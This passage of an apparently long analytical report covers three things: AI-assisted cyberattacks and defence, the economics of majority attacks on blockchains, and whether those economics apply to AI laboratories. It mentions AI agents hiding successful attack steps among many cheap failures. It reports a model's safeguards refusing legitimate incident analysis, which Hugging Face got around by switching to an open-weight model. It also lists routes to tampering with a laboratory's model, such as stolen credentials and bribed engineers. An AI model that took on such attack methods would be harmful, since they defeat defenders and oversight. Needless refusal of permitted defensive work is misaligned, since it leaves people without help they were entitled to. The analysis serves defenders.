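OpenAI said its investigation of the logs used three million GPU hours, which experts consulted by *Fortune* valued at $4 million to $15 million. At the August 2026 rent of $3 an hour for an H100, they would cost $9 million. The blog's ratio of 350 to one isn't evidence about this breach, because it compares a rough estimate of $7 million for the investigation with the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on an unrelated search of OpenBSD.

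The breach is better evidence about scale. Attackers using a human team would have had to pay people for thousands of failed actions, and would probably have given up or chosen their actions more carefully. The agents' failed actions cost little, and they helped hide the successful ones among thousands of weak signals. Hugging Face's system connected the signals but rated the alert too low to wake the staff on call.

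### Defenders and their patches

Defenders can use the same models, and often have better access to the code and the people who wrote it. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC says government teams now find flaws that would once have taken weeks or months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, and said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

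Finding flaws improves security only if someone fixes them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws found. Part of the delay arose because Anthropic had people check the most severe reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming maintainers with false alarms. Similarly, when AISI tested its own platform, reviewing the source code was the easiest method to start but took the most human time.

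Checking reports may get cheaper, since the contractors who reviewed 198 of the Mythos reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But repairs still need a willing maintainer, and only one of the extension developers whom the 2025 researchers contacted replied and fixed the flaw.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). If an average repair cost $5,000, an illustrative figure, the fund could pay for 7,000 repairs. That is substantial compared with the thousands of known flaws, but models will keep finding more. Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult transition, but they think defenders will benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools.

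Restrictions on AI models can also slow defenders down. According to lucavauda, when Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it resembled an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. Attackers can also switch to an open-weight model, though it would be somewhat weaker.

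Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and Anthropic's work on published Microsoft flaws produced its first exploit in 31 minutes. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise companies to install security updates much faster, and automatically where possible. But a company that had automatically installed every new version of LiteLLM would have installed the malicious ones. Waiting a day would have avoided them, because PyPI removed them within hours, but a day's delay wouldn't have stopped the XZ backdoor. A developer could delay routine updates by a few days and install urgent security fixes as soon as someone has checked that they are genuine.

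## What it costs to take over a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record that no company owns and anyone can help to maintain. An attacker can therefore join it, whereas an intruder at an AI company has to get past the company's defences. Whoever supplies enough computing power decides what the record contains. This makes the cost of an attack unusually easy to calculate, and economists have reduced it to three short equations.

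### How strangers keep one record

Suppose people who don't know one another kept track of their payments in a shared online spreadsheet. Digital signatures would prevent them from spending each other's money, because only the holder of an account's secret key can sign for it. But Alice could still send money she doesn't have, send the same money to two people, or delete a payment after receiving the goods. A bank prevents this by controlling the spreadsheet. In 2008, Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, proposed a way to do without the bank. Budish describes how it works:

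1. Users send signed payments to a public waiting list.
2. Computers called miners each gather a block of payments, usually 1,000 to 2,000 of them in Bitcoin, and add a hash of the previous block. Changing an old payment would change every later hash.
3. Each miner searches by trial and error for a number that gives its block a hash starting with many zeros.
4. The first miner to find one publishes the block and collects new coins and the users' fees. The others check the answer, which takes almost no work, and start on the next block.
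5. If two versions of the chain exist, miners follow the one that took more computing work to produce, normally the longer one.

A Bitcoin block from January 2024 has a hash with 19 leading zeros, which a miner would find about once in 75 billion trillion tries. The software adjusts the difficulty roughly every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average.

The fifth step is effectively a vote, and the work in the third step prevents people from gaining extra votes by opening extra accounts. A million accounts sharing one machine find blocks no faster than a single account does, so a miner can only get more votes by paying for more computing. Ethereum, the second most valuable cryptocurrency, switched in 2022 to weighting votes by stake, which is cryptocurrency that participants lock up as collateral. Influence is expensive under either system, but someone with enough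 money can still buy a majority.

### What a majority can and cannot do

A miner with more than half of the network's computing power can secretly build a version of the chain faster than everyone else extends the public one. When the miner publishes it, the other miners' software accepts it as the true record because it contains more work.

According to Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, an attacker who takes over a blockchain can remove their own recent payments, keep other people's payments out of the record, and deprive other miners of their rewards. They can't spend anyone else's coins, which would require the owners' secret keys, or create more coins than the rules allow.

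The best-known use of a majority is double-spending. An attacker might send $10 million in bitcoin to an exchange, wait until the exchange treats the payment as final, and withdraw $10 million in ordinary money. The attacker then publishes a chain in which the same coins went to another of their own accounts, so the exchange no longer has the bitcoin it paid for. *On the Viability of Open-Source Financial Rails* (2024) gives "double-spending" as another name for a majority attack, but an attacker with a majority can also do other things, such as block payments.

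The profit from double-spending is limited to what victims hand over and can't get back. An attacker with a clear majority is almost certain to succeed, and if nobody can identify them, the attack is profitable whenever its value exceeds its direct cost.

### Three equations

Budish measures time in block intervals, which last ten minutes on average in Bitcoin. The first equation describes how much computing power honest miners supply:

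$$N^{*}c = p$$

Here *N*\* is the number of units of computing power, *c* is the cost of running one unit for one interval, including electricity and the rental value of the machine, and *p* is the payment for adding a block. If miners together spent less than *p*, mining would be profitable and newcomers would join. If they spent more, some would lose money and leave. So if the payment is $250,000, miners spend about $250,000 every ten minutes. Miners with cheap electricity can still make a profit, and then the equation describes the last machine worth running.

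The second equation is the condition for security against an outsider:

$$A\,N^{*}c\,t > V$$

The attacker brings *A* times as much computing power as all the honest miners combined, where *A* is greater than 1, and runs it for *t* intervals. The system is secure if the attacker would have to spend more than *V*, the value of the attack.

Because *N*\**c* equals *p*, Budish can substitute one for the other, which gives the third equation:

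$$p > \frac{V}{A\,t}$$

*A* and *t* depend on the attacker's strategy and on how long recipients wait before treating a payment as final, not on how much money is at stake. If *V* becomes a thousand times larger, *p* must too. Most security adds much more to an attacker's costs than to the defender's, as with a lock on a house or modern encryption, which costs vastly more to break than to use. Defending a blockchain costs the same per machine as attacking it, so the defender has no such advantage.

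Timing also favors the attacker, who has to pay only during the attack, while the network has to pay in every interval because an attack could come at any time. In the terms used for AI infrastructure, the attacker faces only a flow cost. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, made a similar complaint in 2016, which Budish credits as an early informal version of his result.

The equations also apply to stake, with *c* as the cost of locking up coins for one interval. They leave out any loss of the attacker's stake or machines, which can make an attack far more expensive.

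### The base case

To put numbers on *A* and *t*, Budish assumes that the attacker spreads the payments over six blocks, and that recipients wait six more before handing anything over. The public chain must therefore grow by 12 blocks, which takes two hours on average, before the attacker can finish. Any further delay depends on whether the attacker's private chain is behind by then. The average length of the attack is

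$$t = w + \sum_{i=0}^{w} \frac{i+1}{A-1}\,P_i$$

where *w* is the 12 blocks and *P*ᵢ is the chance that the attacker is *i* blocks behind when the wait ends. The attacker has to make up those *i* blocks and mine one more, and gains on the public chain by *A* − 1 blocks per interval. An attacker with 1.43 times the honest power who is two blocks behind needs about seven more intervals, or 70 minutes.

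More computing power shortens the attack but costs more per hour. The table shows Budish's results, with the cost in dollars calculated at $250,000 per block.

| Attacker's power relative to honest miners (*A*) | Share of total | Average length | *A* × *t* | Cost before rewards |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.05 | 51% | 9.4 hours | 59.4 | $14.9 million |
| 1.20 | 55% | 3.3 hours | 23.6 | $5.9 million |
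| 1.43 | 59% | 2.3 hours | 20.0 | $5.0 million |
| 2.00 | 67% | 2.0 hours | 24.4 | $6.1 million |
| 5.00 | 83% | 2.0 hours | 60.0 | $15.0 million |

The cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' computing power for 13.99 intervals. An attacker with barely 51 per cent of the total power pays about three times as much, because such a small advantage takes hours to produce a longer chain. Budish suggests that the name "51% attack" may have given people a false sense of security because it brings to mind a long, expensive attack.

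If *A* × *t* is 20, the payment per block must be at least 5 per cent of the value at risk. Securing $1 billion then costs $50 million every ten minutes, or $7.2 billion a day and about $2.6 trillion a year. At 2,000 transactions per block, that comes to $25,000 per transaction, regardless of the transaction's size. Securing $40 billion would cost about $105 trillion a year, roughly the world's economic output in 2023.

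These figures come from Budish's July 2024 draft. His 2025 article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* has the same three equations and also concludes that the cost rises in proportion to the value of an attack and could exceed global output.

Conversely, a payment of $250,000 per block secures about $5 million. That payment was the measured average in the years shortly before Budish's 2024 draft. The number of new coins per block halves about every four years. It fell to 3.125 in April 2024, so, ignoring fees, miners now receive $250,000 per block only if a bitcoin is worth $80,000. Each future halving will halve the amount secured unless the price doubles or users pay much higher fees.

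### Waiting longer and using the system less

The 5 per cent figure depends heavily on the waiting time. If the wait rose from 12 blocks to 1,008, or a week's worth, the attacker would have to sustain the attack for over a week, and the required payment per block would fall to 0.09 per cent of the value at risk. The same $250,000 per block would then secure about $275 million. Few shops could wait a week to be paid, but a bank settling a large debt might. Even with the week-long wait, protecting $10 billion would cost $478 billion a year, more than the roughly $300 billion that the United States spends on police, prisons and courts.

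Another option is to fit more payments into each block. In the $1 billion example, a thousandfold increase would cut the cost per payment from $25,000 to $25. But the total cost would stay at $2.6 trillion, and a system that handled so many more payments would probably give an attacker more to steal.

*V* is the hardest input to estimate, and Budish acknowledges that there is no perfect way to model it. In one version of his calculation, an attacker can double-spend an hour's worth of average honest transactions, and recipients wait an hour. Security then costs 30 per cent of everything users transact. With a one-day wait it costs 3.3 per cent, similar to the cost of card payments. An attacker would presumably choose larger transactions than the average user, which biases these percentages downward. But honest users' payments would take up some of the space in each block, which biases them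 upward.

### Why the net cost can fall to zero

The $5 million in the base case is a gross cost. When the attacker's chain becomes the official one, the attacker collects the reward for every block in it. An attacker with 1.43 times the honest power for 13.99 intervals mines 20 blocks on average and earns 20 × $250,000, or $5 million, which covers the whole cost of the attack. This follows from the first equation, because competition sets the reward equal to the cost of the work, and the software pays dishonest and honest miners the same.

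Budish considers a literal zero unrealistic, because it requires three conditions. The attacker's machines must be as cheap to run as everyone else's. The attack must finish before the software makes mining more difficult, which is likely for an attack that lasts a few hours. The price of the currency must also hold up. If the difficulty doesn't change, his model gives

$$\text{net cost} = A\,t\,p\,(\kappa + \Delta) + \Delta V$$

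where *κ* is the extra cost of the attacker's computing, as a fraction of the honest cost, and Δ is the fractional fall in the currency's price. The last term is there because a lower price also reduces what the attacker gains from double-spending.

Suppose the attacker's costs are 10 per cent above normal and the price falls by 5 per cent. The net cost of the base-case attack is then $750,000 plus 5 per cent of *V*, so the attack breaks even at about $790,000. On these assumptions, the $250,000 payment protects less than a sixth of what the gross calculation suggests. The attacker can't easily avoid the price fall, because Bitcoin miners can't spend a new reward until another 100 blocks have passed. That takes about 17 hours, by which time the victim will probably have noticed the attack.

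Gans and Halaburda (2023), in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains*, show that the net cost of a majority attack can be negative for an existing miner. A miner with 60 per cent of the network's power expects to add 60 blocks over 100 block intervals by following the rules. If it moves all its machines to a private chain, it still mines about 60 blocks at the same cost. When that chain replaces the public one, the final record has only 60 blocks instead of 100, so the miner can fill them with the payments that carry the highest fees. If, for illustration, fees rise from $50,000 to $55,000 per block, the miner gains $300,000 without cheating any user out of money.

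The other miners lose the rewards for about 40 blocks. Gans and Halaburda expect some of them to quit, which would leave fewer miners controlling the remaining power. They also warn that an attacker could attack in short bursts, which would be harder to detect than double-spending because no victim has lost a payment. A miner with less than half the power can profit in the same way by adding outside machines, provided they aren't too expensive.

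The extra profit depends on fees, which have historically been small compared with the value of new coins, so this profit should matter more as fewer new coins are issued. The result also assumes that nobody outside the system responds, and Gans and Halaburda conclude that the security of blockchains depends on social forces that the software doesn't provide.

### Renting and bribing

Nakamoto argued that even a greedy person who owned most of the computing power would earn more by following the rules and collecting new coins than by undermining their own wealth. This argument works best for a long-term owner, because a renter has no future mining income to protect. Joseph Bonneau, a computer scientist whom Budish credits with an early version of the zero-cost result, pointed out in 2016 that an attacker can rent a majority of the computing power or bribe its owners.

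The attacker could hire machines through a rental market, or set up a mining pool, a group whose members share their rewards, and pay miners more than the going rate to join. Hiring existing miners also removes their computing power from the honest network, so the attacker needs only a little over half of the network's current power, rather than the more than 100% needed with new machines.

Bribing miners can cost an attacker little. In the base case, honest miners expect to earn $5 million for the 20 blocks. If they accept a 5 per cent premium, the attacker pays them $5.25 million and collects $5 million in rewards, for a net cost of $250,000. The 5 per cent premium is illustrative, and miners would want more if they expected the attack to reduce the value of their coins or machines. But each small miner might take the bribe anyway, reasoning that the attack will go ahead regardless.

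Victims can also pay for computing power to fight an attack. A miner who has just earned a reward on the public chain will lose it if the attack succeeds, and an exchange about to lose $10 million should be willing to pay nearly that much to stop it. A victim that can quickly hire a majority of the computing power can extend the original chain until it is the longest again. Moroz and colleagues (2020), whose work Budish discusses, show that the threat of such a counterattack can deter the first attack. Budish objects that every large user would have to be ready to carry out a majority attack at a moment's notice, which seems a demanding requirement for a bank.

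An attacker can acquire votes cheaply for a short time by borrowing money. In April 2022, somebody borrowed enough to gain temporary control of the votes in Beanstalk Farms, a cryptocurrency project, and then voted to transfer its funds to accounts they controlled. The project lost $182 million. The attacker targeted the project's voting rules rather than the blockchain beneath it, but the expense was the kind Bonneau described, a short loan instead of a purchase.

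### The record of attacks

The first large majority attack on a well-known cryptocurrency came in May 2018, within weeks of Budish's first public draft. The target was Bitcoin Gold, a fork of Bitcoin, meaning a separate currency that split off from the original chain. Budish has since compiled a list of attacks on forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum, including these:

| Target and date | Reported amount stolen | Longest stretch rewritten | Equivalent time |
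|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | $18.6 million | 22 blocks | 3.7 hours |
| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks | 30 minutes |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | $72,000 | 16 blocks | 2.7 hours |
| Ethereum Classic, 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks | 13 hours |
| Ethereum Classic, 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks | 15 hours |
| Ethereum Classic, 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 blocks | 25 hours |

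The amounts come from press reports and measure what victims lost. Budish's list doesn't include the attackers' costs, but the equations allow a rough estimate for the largest theft. Bitcoin Gold was worth about $1 billion at the time. It had roughly 17 million coins and paid miners 12.5 new ones per block, so each block earned a miner about $735. Replacing 22 blocks requires mining at least 23 new ones, which would have cost about $17,000 at normal mining costs, before subtracting any rewards the attacker collected. Even if the thieves needed ten attempts, they would have spent less than 1 per cent of the $18.6 million they stole.

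That is what the theory predicts for a small currency whose users can move large sums. The attacks on Ethereum Classic also fit the theory. The same graphics cards could mine it and the much larger Ethereum, so an attacker could rent them for a day and their owners could then return them to their usual work. Three attacks in one month suggest that the first did little to make the next one harder. The cryptocurrency press speculated that some attackers on these forks wanted to damage the currencies as well as steal.

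Bitcoin is much harder to reconcile with the base case. A payment of $250,000 per block should protect only about $5 million, and an attacker could surely find more than that to double-spend. Yet as of July 2024, Budish knew of no majority attack on Bitcoin or on Ethereum itself. A mining pool called GHash briefly held about 51 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power in June 2014 but didn't use it to rewrite the record.

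Part of the explanation is that an attacker couldn't rent enough mining machines, because nobody has that many to spare. Specialised chips have dominated Bitcoin mining since 2013, and ordinary computers are far too slow to compete. Budish estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computing equipment would supply about 0.05 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power. Matching the network in August 2023 would have taken about 2.3 million of a leading manufacturer's machines, so the base-case attack would have needed 3.3 million. The equations include the rent on those machines for 2.3 hours, but an outsider would have to buy most of them, and they have almost no use except mining.

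## Penalties, and the assumptions behind economic security

An attacker who buys millions of mining machines still owns them when the attack ends. If Bitcoin continues as before, the machines keep most of their value, and the attack costs only a few hours' use of them (a flow cost). If the attack makes the machines worthless, the attacker loses the whole purchase price (a stock cost).

### How much the loss of capital adds

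Budish splits the cost of running one unit of computing power for one block interval into two parts:

$$c = rC + \eta$$

*C* is the price of a unit, *r* is the cost of capital per interval, which covers interest and depreciation, and *η* is the cost of electricity and other running expenses. An outsider needs at least as many units as the honest miners have, and so loses at least *N*\**C* if the attack makes those units worthless. The condition for security becomes *N*\**C* > *V*, leaving out the flow cost, which is tiny by comparison.

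Miners spend *p* on each block. If *μ* is the share of that spending that goes on capital, then *rN*\**C* = *μp*, and the payment per block must satisfy

$$p > \frac{r}{\mu}\,V$$

Budish estimates *μ* at 0.4 and puts the cost of capital at 50 per cent a year because mining chips go out of date quickly and mining is risky. That makes *r* about 0.0008 per cent per ten-minute block, and *r*/*μ* about 0.002 per cent. The required payment was 5 per cent of the value at risk without the loss of capital, so including that loss reduces it about 2,500-fold.

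On the same estimates, a payment of $250,000 per block implies that miners own $12.5 billion of machines. The 2.3 million machines that would have matched Bitcoin's network in August 2023 cost a similar amount at retail, about $11.5 billion at $4,983 each. An existing miner can attack with half the network's machines, so it risks about $6.25 billion. That is still over a thousand times the $5 million that the flow cost alone protects, which may explain why nobody has carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin.

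Security is still expensive on this basis. Protecting $1 billion costs $20,000 per block, or about $1.05 billion a year. Stake could be much cheaper, because it doesn't wear out and uses hardly any electricity. If its owners wanted a return of, for illustration, 4 per cent a year and *μ* were close to 1, protecting $1 billion would cost about $40 million a year.

All these savings depend on the attacker losing the capital. That can happen because the currency collapses, the blockchain's rules confiscate the capital, or somebody outside the system punishes the attacker.

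### Collapse and sabotage

A majority attack on a major currency would be widely reported and might crash its price. Mining machines would then lose value faster than the currency, while stake would fall only in line with it. On Budish's estimates, 60 cents of each dollar of mining income pays for electricity and other running costs, and 40 cents pays for the machines. If the price of bitcoin falls permanently by 20 per cent, each dollar of income becomes 80 cents. Running costs still take 60 cents, which leaves 20 cents for the machines and halves their value. A permanent fall of 40 per cent makes them worthless.

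A price crash is far from certain. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) say in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that there is only weak evidence that double-spending causes one. Bitcoin's users could instead deliberately destroy the machines' value by changing the hash function that miners have to compute, because the specialised chips can compute only the current one. Vitalik Buterin has pointed out that this works only once, because after a second attack there would be no specialised chips left to make useless, and the attacker could keep attacking.

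Either way, honest people lose as much as the attacker does. Holders of the currency lose savings, and honest miners lose the value of their machines. This makes collapse an unattractive penalty and gives some people a reason to attack. The purpose of a sabotage attack is the damage itself, not revenue from the system attacked. Budish credits Meni Rosenfeld with first raising this possibility for Bitcoin, in 2014. Rosenfeld had in mind attackers who wanted to protect the existing financial system or who had bet on a lower price.

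Such a bet is called a short position, and it gains in proportion to the fall. Suppose the price halves permanently, which makes the machines worthless. An outsider who has spent $12.5 billion on machines would need a short position of $25 billion to break even, while an existing miner with half the network's machines would need $12.5 billion. In April 2024, according to Budish, open bitcoin futures contracts totaled about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and about $24 billion on the main cryptocurrency exchanges. The outsider would therefore have needed a position about as large as the whole market on the cryptocurrency exchanges, which looks impossible to build, and the miner would have needed about half of it, which is very difficult.

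The obstacle is shrinking as the futures market grows. When Budish wrote his first draft in June 2018, open bitcoin futures on the Chicago exchanges came to only about $160 million. A saboteur who doesn't care about money doesn't need the futures market. All bitcoins together have been worth as much as $1.4 trillion, which gives some idea of how much holders could lose, but not of how much anyone would gain.

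A larger fall in the currency's price would therefore give a thief more to lose but a saboteur more to gain.

### Confiscating the stake

Slashing automatically confiscates the stake of a participant shown to have broken the rules. It is possible only where the capital exists on the blockchain itself. Ethereum's software can cancel coins that it has already locked up, but Bitcoin's can't seize miners' hardware.

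In Ethereum's proof-of-stake system, participants who lock up coins are called validators, and validators holding roughly two-thirds of all stake must sign a block before it becomes final. Suppose there are 300 validators with equal stakes, and an attacker gets two conflicting blocks finalised, one paying an exchange and the other returning the same coins to the attacker. At least 200 validators signed each block, so at least 100 must have signed both. An honest validator never does that, and the pairs of signatures prove which validators did. The protocol can then destroy those validators' stake and leave everyone else's alone.

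Budish and colleagues formally define what slashing is supposed to achieve. They call a system "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it meets two conditions: honest participants can always recover the full value of what they put in, and any attacker who leaves them with conflicting records is at some point unable to recover everything. The definition holds the price of the currency fixed, so a crash can't count as a punishment.

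The definition requires the attacker to lose something, but the loss need not exceed what the attack is worth, so a system could meet the definition and still be profitable to attack. The definition also covers only conflicting records, not attackers who stop the system from working.

### When targeted punishment is possible

Whether any system can meet the definition depends on whether honest participants may go offline and whether there is a known limit on how long messages take to arrive. Budish and colleagues proved a result for each of three combinations of these conditions.

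| Honest participants | Message delays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May be offline | Known limit | Impossible if the attacker has half of the resources |
| Stakeholders always online | No known limit | Impossible if the attacker has a third |
| Stakeholders always online | Known limit | Possible if the attacker has less than two-thirds |

If a system has to keep working when many honest participants are offline, as Bitcoin does, no rule can punish attackers without sometimes punishing honest participants. Suppose two groups, X and Y, have equal resources, and the members of X are attackers. They cut themselves off and run the system among themselves, confirming their own payments, while Y carries on without them. Later X publishes everything at once. A newcomer now sees two complete records and can't tell which group was hiding and which thought the other was offline. A rule that punishes X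 here would also punish X if Y had been the one hiding, because the messages would look exactly the same.

An attacker with less than half of Bitcoin's computing power can't reliably rewrite the record. So any attacker strong enough to succeed can also escape targeted punishment. The same result rules out slashing in proof-of-stake systems that follow the longest chain. Ethereum therefore had to make two changes in 2022 for slashing to work, replacing computing power with stake and adding a voting procedure that finalises blocks.

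Suppose that every honest stakeholder is online, but messages can take any length of time to arrive. The stake is divided equally among three groups, X, Y and Z, and only Y is dishonest. The connection between X and Z fails. Y tells X that it has heard nothing from Z, and tells Z that it has heard nothing from X. The system is supposed to keep working when nearly a third of the stake is silent, so X and Y keep confirming payments together, and so do Y and Z. This produces two conflicting records, and in both of them Y withdraws all of its stake and sells it. When the connection returns, X and Z discover the fraud, but Y has already sold its stake, so there is nothing left to confiscate and even a crash in the currency would not hurt it.

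The escape route closes if the honest participants know that they can always reach one another within some fixed time, and if withdrawals take longer than that. Ordinary messages may take a second or so, while in an emergency people might need days or weeks to make contact by other means. Budish and colleagues designed a system that runs at the speed of ordinary messages and uses the longer limit only for withdrawals and for recovery after an attack. It works in these steps:

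1. The system divides time into epochs, and the set of validators can change only between epochs. Stake that is leaving stays locked until the epoch ends.
2. Two-thirds of the stake must sign each block. An attacker with less than that can't finalise a block without some honest signatures, so honest validators finish the epoch within the emergency limit of one another.
3. Validators vote three times on each block. The usual two rounds can leave honest validators without the proof of guilt for too long, but with three rounds they all receive it before the guilty stake is released.
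4. Honest validators take turns with the others at proposing a new starting point, which keeps every payment from earlier epochs and removes the guilty stake. They repeat this until they agree.

The last step works because honest validators end up with a majority of the remaining stake. An attacker who starts with 60 per cent of the total loses at least 33.3 percentage points and keeps at most 26.7, while honest validators keep their 40.

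The attacker loses at least a third of all the stake in the system. An attacker who held exactly a third loses everything, and one who held half keeps at most a third of their holding. If the total stake were worth an illustrative $90 billion, the minimum penalty would be $30 billion, and an attack worth $40 billion would still be profitable at that penalty. Victims may also not recover their losses, since the new starting point need not include payments from the epoch in which the attack happened.

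No design can do better against larger attackers without giving something up. *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security* (2022), by Ertem Nusret Tas and colleagues, proves this, and Budish relies on that proof. An attacker with two-thirds of the stake can approve their own withdrawals before anybody confirms the punishment, which Budish compares to controlling the legal system. Designers can raise the two-thirds limit by requiring more signatures. If 90 per cent of the stake has to sign, slashing can work against attackers with less than 90 per cent, but somebody with a little over 10 per cent can stop the system by refusing to sign.

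Ethereum shares several features with this design, including slashing and long withdrawal delays, but not its three rounds of voting. The theorem shows that a system like Ethereum can make attackers pay, but it doesn't prove that Ethereum itself always would.

### Halting the chain

An attacker with more than a third of Ethereum's stake can halt it just by staying silent, because the remaining validators can't reach two-thirds. Silence leaves no contradictory signatures, and a validator whose computer has crashed looks the same as one who is refusing to vote. Ethereum responds with an inactivity leak, a penalty on silent stake that starts small and grows. Budish calculated what a halt would cost the attacker under the rules in force in April 2024, as a percentage of the total honest stake:

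| Length of halt | Two-thirds must sign | 90 per cent must sign |
|---|---:|---:|
| One day | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Two days | 0.37% | 0.08% |
| One week | 4.68% | 1.04% |
| Two weeks | 20.53% | 4.56% |

The attacker's cost rises roughly with the square of the halt's length. If the honest stake were worth $100 billion, again an illustration, a one-day halt would cost the attacker $90 million and a two-week halt would cost $20.5 billion. Short halts are therefore cheap compared with double-spending. Their low cost matters little while people use Ethereum mostly for speculation, but it would matter a great deal if banks settled their debts on it.

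Raising the penalty is difficult because it can also fall on honest validators. *Babylon* (2022) shows that an inactivity leak can take their stake with a probability too large to ignore. The paper also proves that, without some extra source of trust, no proof-of-stake system can identify who caused a halt, even on a reliable network. According to *Bitcoin-Enhanced Proof-of-Stake Security*, using Bitcoin as an independent clock solves this problem only if the system uploads its blocks to Bitcoin in full.

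*Accountable Liveness* (2025) shows how to identify validators who are stalling, provided that the attacker's share and the network's unreliability stay within certain limits. It also proves that this is impossible beyond those limits. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of one family of voting protocols, the method divides time into periods of fixed length and assumes more about message delivery than these protocols normally do. An honest validator can then work out which messages the others must have received in time, and therefore which votes they should have cast.

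### Punishment from outside

Courts can also seize an attacker's capital and other assets, and imprison the attacker. Someone who shorted a currency and then attacked it might well go to prison. Budish agrees that this would work, but objects that blockchains were supposed to operate without governments. If users ultimately rely on the courts, they are paying for expensive decentralised security on top of the cheaper protection that banks already have.

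Ethereum's supporters have another outside remedy, usually called social recovery. If an attacker takes over the chain, users can agree through forums, calls and meetings to follow a different version of the chain that leaves out the attacker's stake. According to Ethereum's documentation, which Budish quotes, the only real defences against an attacker with two-thirds of the stake are the enormous cost of acquiring it and this fallback to the "social layer".

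Social recovery has one advantage over a court, because users only have to identify the guilty accounts, not their owners. But it relies on people trusting one another's word about what happened, and nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to organise. Budish suspects that the legal system would become involved anyway if large sums were in dispute.

### What the argument assumes

The case for economic security depends on six assumptions. Proof of stake addresses each of them, some better than others.

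1. There is a known threshold. Without one, nobody can calculate how many votes an attacker has to buy. In a system that counts only active participants, an attacker with 30 per cent of the stake has 43 per cent of the votes when another 30 per cent is offline. Defenders of proof of stake can reply that the blockchain records how much stake there is, which Bitcoin can't do for machines. Budish and colleagues also see inactivity leaks as a way of keeping honest validators online, so that the threshold stays where the designers put it.

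2. Votes have a price, and the attacker has to pay it. The calculation fails if somebody steals validators' secret keys, because the stake that the protocol then slashes belongs to the victims. Defenders can reply that owners who stand to lose their whole stake have good reason to guard their keys. That is true of each owner separately, but it is less reassuring if many of them use the same software.

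3. The attacker wants money. A saboteur, such as a hostile state, may accept a loss that would deter any thief. Slashing doesn't remove this motive, but it makes repetition expensive. A Bitcoin attacker can use the same machines again, whereas each successful slashing destroys at least a third of the stake then in place. An attacker who started with less than five-ninths of the stake must buy more before trying again. One who started with five-ninths or more may still hold a third of what remains, which is enough to sign another pair of conflicting blocks.

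4. Misconduct is visible, and others can prove who was responsible. If they can't, the system has to choose between letting attackers off and punishing innocent people. Conflicting signatures meet this requirement well. For silence, defenders have only the inactivity leak and the newer methods of assigning blame, which need a more dependable network.

5. Punishment arrives before the attacker can leave. Otherwise the attacker sells the stake and the protocol has nothing to take. The defenders' answer is a long withdrawal delay, which works as long as it exceeds the time honest validators need to communicate in an emergency. The delay has a cost, because nobody can spend locked coins. Budish points out that a currency people actually use can have only part of its supply locked up, which limits how much an attacker stands to lose.

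6. Nobody buys or coerces the honest participants together. As with miners, a small bribe may be enough when the only penalty is a collapse in price. Research that Budish and colleagues cite finds that targeted slashing changes this, because a validator with $1 million at stake would want a bribe of about that size to risk losing it. But the protection disappears if the briber can convince validators that two-thirds of the stake will go along, since the protocol can't then punish any of them. The last defence is social recovery, which requires enough users to agree on the honest version of the record, and the attacker must not have bought or coerced them as well.

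## Whether the blockchain argument carries over to AI

The economic case for blockchain security depends on the cost of gaining control, because an attacker must supply a known share of the machines or the stake. A company that trains its own model doesn't give control to whoever supplies the most machines, so the argument mostly fails there. It fits better for a few smaller projects that train or run models on strangers' computers. But somebody has to check whether each participant in these projects did the work honestly, a problem that payments don't have.

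### Matching a laboratory's computers

Computing power decides Bitcoin's record of transactions, so an attacker could alter the record by buying enough of it. An AI laboratory's engineers choose the data and code for its model and run them on the laboratory's own machines. An attacker who spent $7.5 billion on 100,000 chips to match one of the laboratory's clusters could train a rival model, but this would not change the laboratory's model.

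The cost of controlling a laboratory's model is closer to the cost of the cheapest way in:

$$C_{\text{control}} = \min(C_1, C_2, \ldots, C_n)$$

Each *C* is the cost of one route, such as stealing an administrator's password, bribing an engineer or planting a malicious package in the training code. If these cost, for example, $200,000, $2 million and $500,000, the attacker steals the password and pays $200,000. That cost stays the same if the laboratory buys ten times as many chips or doubles the cost of bribing an engineer. In a blockchain, by contrast, every additional honest miner makes a majority more expensive to obtain.

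Extra copies don't help much against an attacker either. Budish and colleagues compare blockchains with a corporation that keeps a database on several servers. To keep working when *k* servers fail, the corporation commonly needs 2*k* + 1 or 3*k* + 1 servers, so surviving three failures takes seven or ten. Those numbers are based on failures caused by broken hardware and software bugs, but an attacker with the right administrator's account could change all ten servers at once.

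There is no well-documented public case of anyone altering a frontier model through a single account. The theft at C&M Software shows how much one employee's login can be worth outside AI. The table applies the six assumptions behind economic security to a centralised laboratory.

| Assumption | Does it hold at a laboratory? |
|---|---|
| There is a known threshold | No. One account may be enough unless the laboratory requires several approvals. |
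| The attacker has to pay for votes | No. There are no votes, and an intruder can steal access. |
| The attacker wants money | Sometimes, as with any target. |
| Others can see and prove misconduct | Usually for an outage. A backdoor can stay hidden for months. |
| Punishment arrives before the attacker leaves | Often for employees, rarely for anonymous outsiders. |
| Nobody buys the honest participants together | Only if the few people with access are hard to bribe or threaten. |

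A laboratory still has some advantages over a blockchain. It knows who its employees are, can withhold their shares and can take them to court. It can also recover from an attack on its own by reloading a clean earlier copy of its model, provided it has kept one and notices the tampering. Blockchain users have to agree on which version of the record to follow.

### Training on strangers' machines

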